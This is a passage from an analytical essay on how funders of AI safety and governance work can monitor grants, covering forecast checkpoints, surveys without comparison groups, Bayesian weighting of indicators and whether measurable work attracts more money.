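Lewars argues in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that funders should turn theories of change into checkpoints. The funder and the grantee agree on a few outcomes before the grant is paid, the grantee estimates the probability of each, and the two score the outcomes once a year. One climate group gave itself a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 25% chance of defending certain energy loans and other funding.

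Lewars advises large donors and sells this kind of monitoring, so he has an interest in promoting it, but he gives a good example of why it matters. A grantee reported making 20 policy recommendations but, when pressed, said that only four had been even partly implemented. He also cites a finding by the think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

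A funder can use the probabilities that grantees give their checkpoints to tell bad luck from overconfidence. A grantee that correctly gives five independent checkpoints a 30% chance each will still miss all five about 17% of the time. If four grantees with the same forecasts miss all 20 checkpoints, luck is a poor explanation, because with accurate forecasts that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. A funder can therefore learn more about calibration from its whole portfolio than from one grantee.

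Grantees can also miss checkpoints for reasons unrelated to their work. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* considers whether two organisations will publicly name tools from the research group Transluce in official evaluations. Many AI developers and government institutes already use these tools privately, but they rarely credit outside toolmakers. Transluce might therefore miss this checkpoint only because its users didn't credit it publicly.

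### Tracing where a policy came from

Funders can also start from a law and work backwards to find out who influenced it, which is process tracing applied to a law's origins instead of its effects. Lewars suggests looking for language in bills taken directly from a grantee's publications, and phoning congressional staff to ask how influential the grantee was. Shared language would be strong evidence if it were an unusual definition that appeared first in the grantee's report, and weak evidence if it were a phrase such as "independent audit" that a dozen groups might have used.

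Even clear influence over a policy memo may not affect the decision. A commenter on Lewars's post recalled an organisation reporting that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had done the opposite of what the memo recommended.

### Surveys and missing comparison groups

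Coefficient has used surveys to evaluate its field-building grants. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that in 2023 her team at Coefficient asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed relatively likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without being prompted with names, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

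The survey is good evidence that funded programmes played a part in many careers. It does not show how often the programmes succeed, because the team did not survey a matching group of participants who had left the field. If 200 people in the field credited a programme, the survey results would be the same whether the programme had reached 300 students or 10,000. Such a survey also cannot show how many people would have entered the field anyway.

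Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. In a survey by the research fellowship MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But those two answers express very different levels of confidence, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated might have found another way into the field.

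She suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose 12 of the 20 people just above the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, and so do 10 of the 20 just below it. The programme could advertise a placement rate of 60%, but its estimated effect would be only 10 percentage points. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take almost 400 people on each side, so programmes would have to pool their data.

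Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. He also argued that near-term proxies for reductions in existential risk could be highly misleading. That is a good reason not to treat a placement study as a measure of risk, but it could still show whether the programme places people who would otherwise work elsewhere. Kidd added that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail but never shared the investigations publicly. Other donors therefore cannot check some of the best evidence about the programme.

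### Bets that mostly fail

Coefficient has long practised hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for a few very large successes. On average, a grant with a 2% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths does as much good as one certain to prevent 200. Lewars is comfortable with one success in eight, provided both sides knew the odds from the start. If each of eight independent grants had a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight would fail about 34% of the time, so eight failures would not show that the funder had chosen badly.

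This approach is easier to defend when the funder can recognise a hit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists global health grants that saved over 100,000 lives among the organisation's biggest successes. For AI safety, it lists jump-starting the field and supporting researchers and organisations that went on to do important work. That may be a great achievement, but it describes growth in the field rather than a reduction in risk.

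MATS is the letter's example of an early AI bet that paid off. Coefficient made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. Nobody can find out how much safer these fellows have made the world as directly as a venture capitalist can find out what a start-up is worth by selling it.

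### How much an indicator should change a funder's mind

Suppose a funder gives a programme a 30% chance of lowering the risk. It picks an indicator that improves 60% of the time if the programme works and 40% of the time if it does not. If the indicator improves, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%

Three independent indicators that all improved would raise it to 59%. But three reports based on the same payroll data, for example, would leave it near 39%, because the second and third would add almost no new evidence.

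It also matters who chooses what to report. Suppose the grantee tracks eight independent indicators of the same quality and mentions only three that improved. At least three would improve 95% of the time if the programme worked and 68% of the time if it didn't. The funder should then raise its estimate of the chance that the programme worked only to about 37%, less than if one indicator chosen in advance had improved. If the funder learned that the other five had not improved, its estimate should fall to 16%.

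| What the funder learns | Estimated chance that the programme works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One indicator chosen in advance improves | 39% |
| One indicator chosen in advance does not improve | 22% |
| Three independent indicators all improve | 59% |
| Three indicators from the same source all improve | About 39% |
| At least three of eight improve, and the grantee does not mention the rest | 37% |
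| Exactly three of eight improve, and the grantee reports all eight | 16% |

The 60% and 40% are the weak point in this calculation. A funder can estimate such figures for a malaria programme from earlier programmes with known results, but would have to guess them for structural risk. If the indicator were equally likely to improve whether or not the programme worked, no number of improvements should change the estimate.

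### Counting people and money

Field-building counts are popular because they are easier to collect. *Field Building Analysis* summarises a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in AI safety, 600 of them in technical roles. Since 2020, the technical workforce has grown by 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by 30%. At those rates, the technical workforce would double in about 3.6 years and the non-technical workforce in about 2.6.

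Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people working full-time in the field in 2025. Many fellowships last only a few months, and someone who completes two could be counted twice. A fellow may also take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, in which case the placement adds nobody to the field.

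Counts of papers have a similar weakness. A team can turn one result into three papers without learning anything more, and AI makes papers easier to write. A paper that leads a government to abandon a bad policy also counts the same as one that nobody uses.

Funding has grown much faster than the number of people working in the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Some of this growth pays for computing power and higher salaries, so research may grow by less than the sixfold increase in funding. Coefficient describes the dollar figures as a proxy for finding many opportunities it is excited about, and says moving money is not its ultimate goal.

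*Field Building Analysis* puts all philanthropic funding for the field in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, which is less than Coefficient alone reports committing that year. The two sources must be counting different things.

Even a perfect count would not show that the risk had fallen. A town may hire more firefighters because it has had more fires, and the AI safety field may likewise be growing because the danger is growing. If the number of safety researchers rose by 30% while the number of people building powerful AI doubled, there would be fewer safety researchers for each builder. Field-building can also do harm, as Asya acknowledges, although she expects thoughtful efforts to be very positive overall. Some participants may use what they learn to make AI more capable, and people worried about AI risk helped found some of the companies now racing one another.

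Total growth in the AI safety field is also a poor measure of growth in structural work. 80,000 Hours considers the best interventions against gradual disempowerment unclear and mainly recommends more research. It still marks its profile of the problem "exploratory", though this label describes the depth of the profile rather than the size of the field. A thousand new researchers testing individual models would greatly enlarge the AI safety field without necessarily improving our understanding of gradual disempowerment.

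### Whether measurable work attracts the money

If funders prefer results they can check, they may neglect structural risk. Some evidence fits this worry. Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and its chief executive explained in a letter that better AI had made empirical safety work more tractable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* especially prioritized understanding and evaluating how AI systems cooperate, and excluded educational and advocacy projects.

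A field can be tractable even when its progress is hard to measure. Coefficient also thought the field now had useful research approaches and mainly lacked money and people, which would be a reason to spend more even if the results were hard to measure.

Field-building is a strong counterexample. Asya's team gave away over $150 million in 2025, almost as much as the technical safety team, although its surveys lacked a comparison group. Thomas-Walters found that better-funded talent programmes tended to publish less rigorous evidence. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd thinks it did so because it had struggled to raise money, while richer programmes had less reason to. If so, weak funding led to better measurement, but this does not seem to have attracted much money.

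Governance work has received large grants too. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on subjects including AI standards and international governance. Coefficient closed its call for governance proposals so its staff would have time to look for critical gaps themselves, but it expected to give more to governance in total in 2026. Granted AI also lists a $10 million fund, backed by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and others, for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents.

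A shortage of structural work could have other explanations. Forethought, a research group that studies questions such as how to prevent AI-enabled coups, says that most work so far has addressed misaligned AI, partly because early work made the case for addressing it. According to *Forethought has room for more funding*, the group relies mostly on private donors who share its outlook because its work is unusual, although Coefficient and another large funder, Longview Philanthropy, have endorsed it. Donors may be avoiding unfamiliar ideas rather than ideas that are hard to measure.

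Grant totals cannot distinguish between these explanations. Coefficient's headline figures do not list governance separately, and lists of grants leave out rejected applications. A 10% share of the money for structural work would suggest neglect if such work made up 40% of good applications, but not if it made up 10%. Funders could test this by having outsiders label past applications, including rejected ones, by subject and by whether anyone could check the results within two years. They could then compare approval rates for proposals that reviewers had rated equally important.

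Funders can also have good reason to prefer work they can check. Suppose every programme costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of working. If the first $1 million pays for a pilot that reliably shows whether the programme works, a funder with $37 million can pilot ten programmes and spend the remaining $9 million on each of the three or so that succeed. Without a reliable pilot, it can fund 3.7 programmes, of which 1.1 will work on average. A programme that cannot be tested would therefore have to do about 2.7 times as much good when it works to be an equally good investment.

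Some structural work could meet that standard if the risks it addresses are large enough. The advantage of checkable work also depends on the pilot measuring the right thing. If three of the ten pilots passed for reasons unrelated to the risk, the funder would have only 0.9 working programmes on average, fewer than if it had skipped the pilots.
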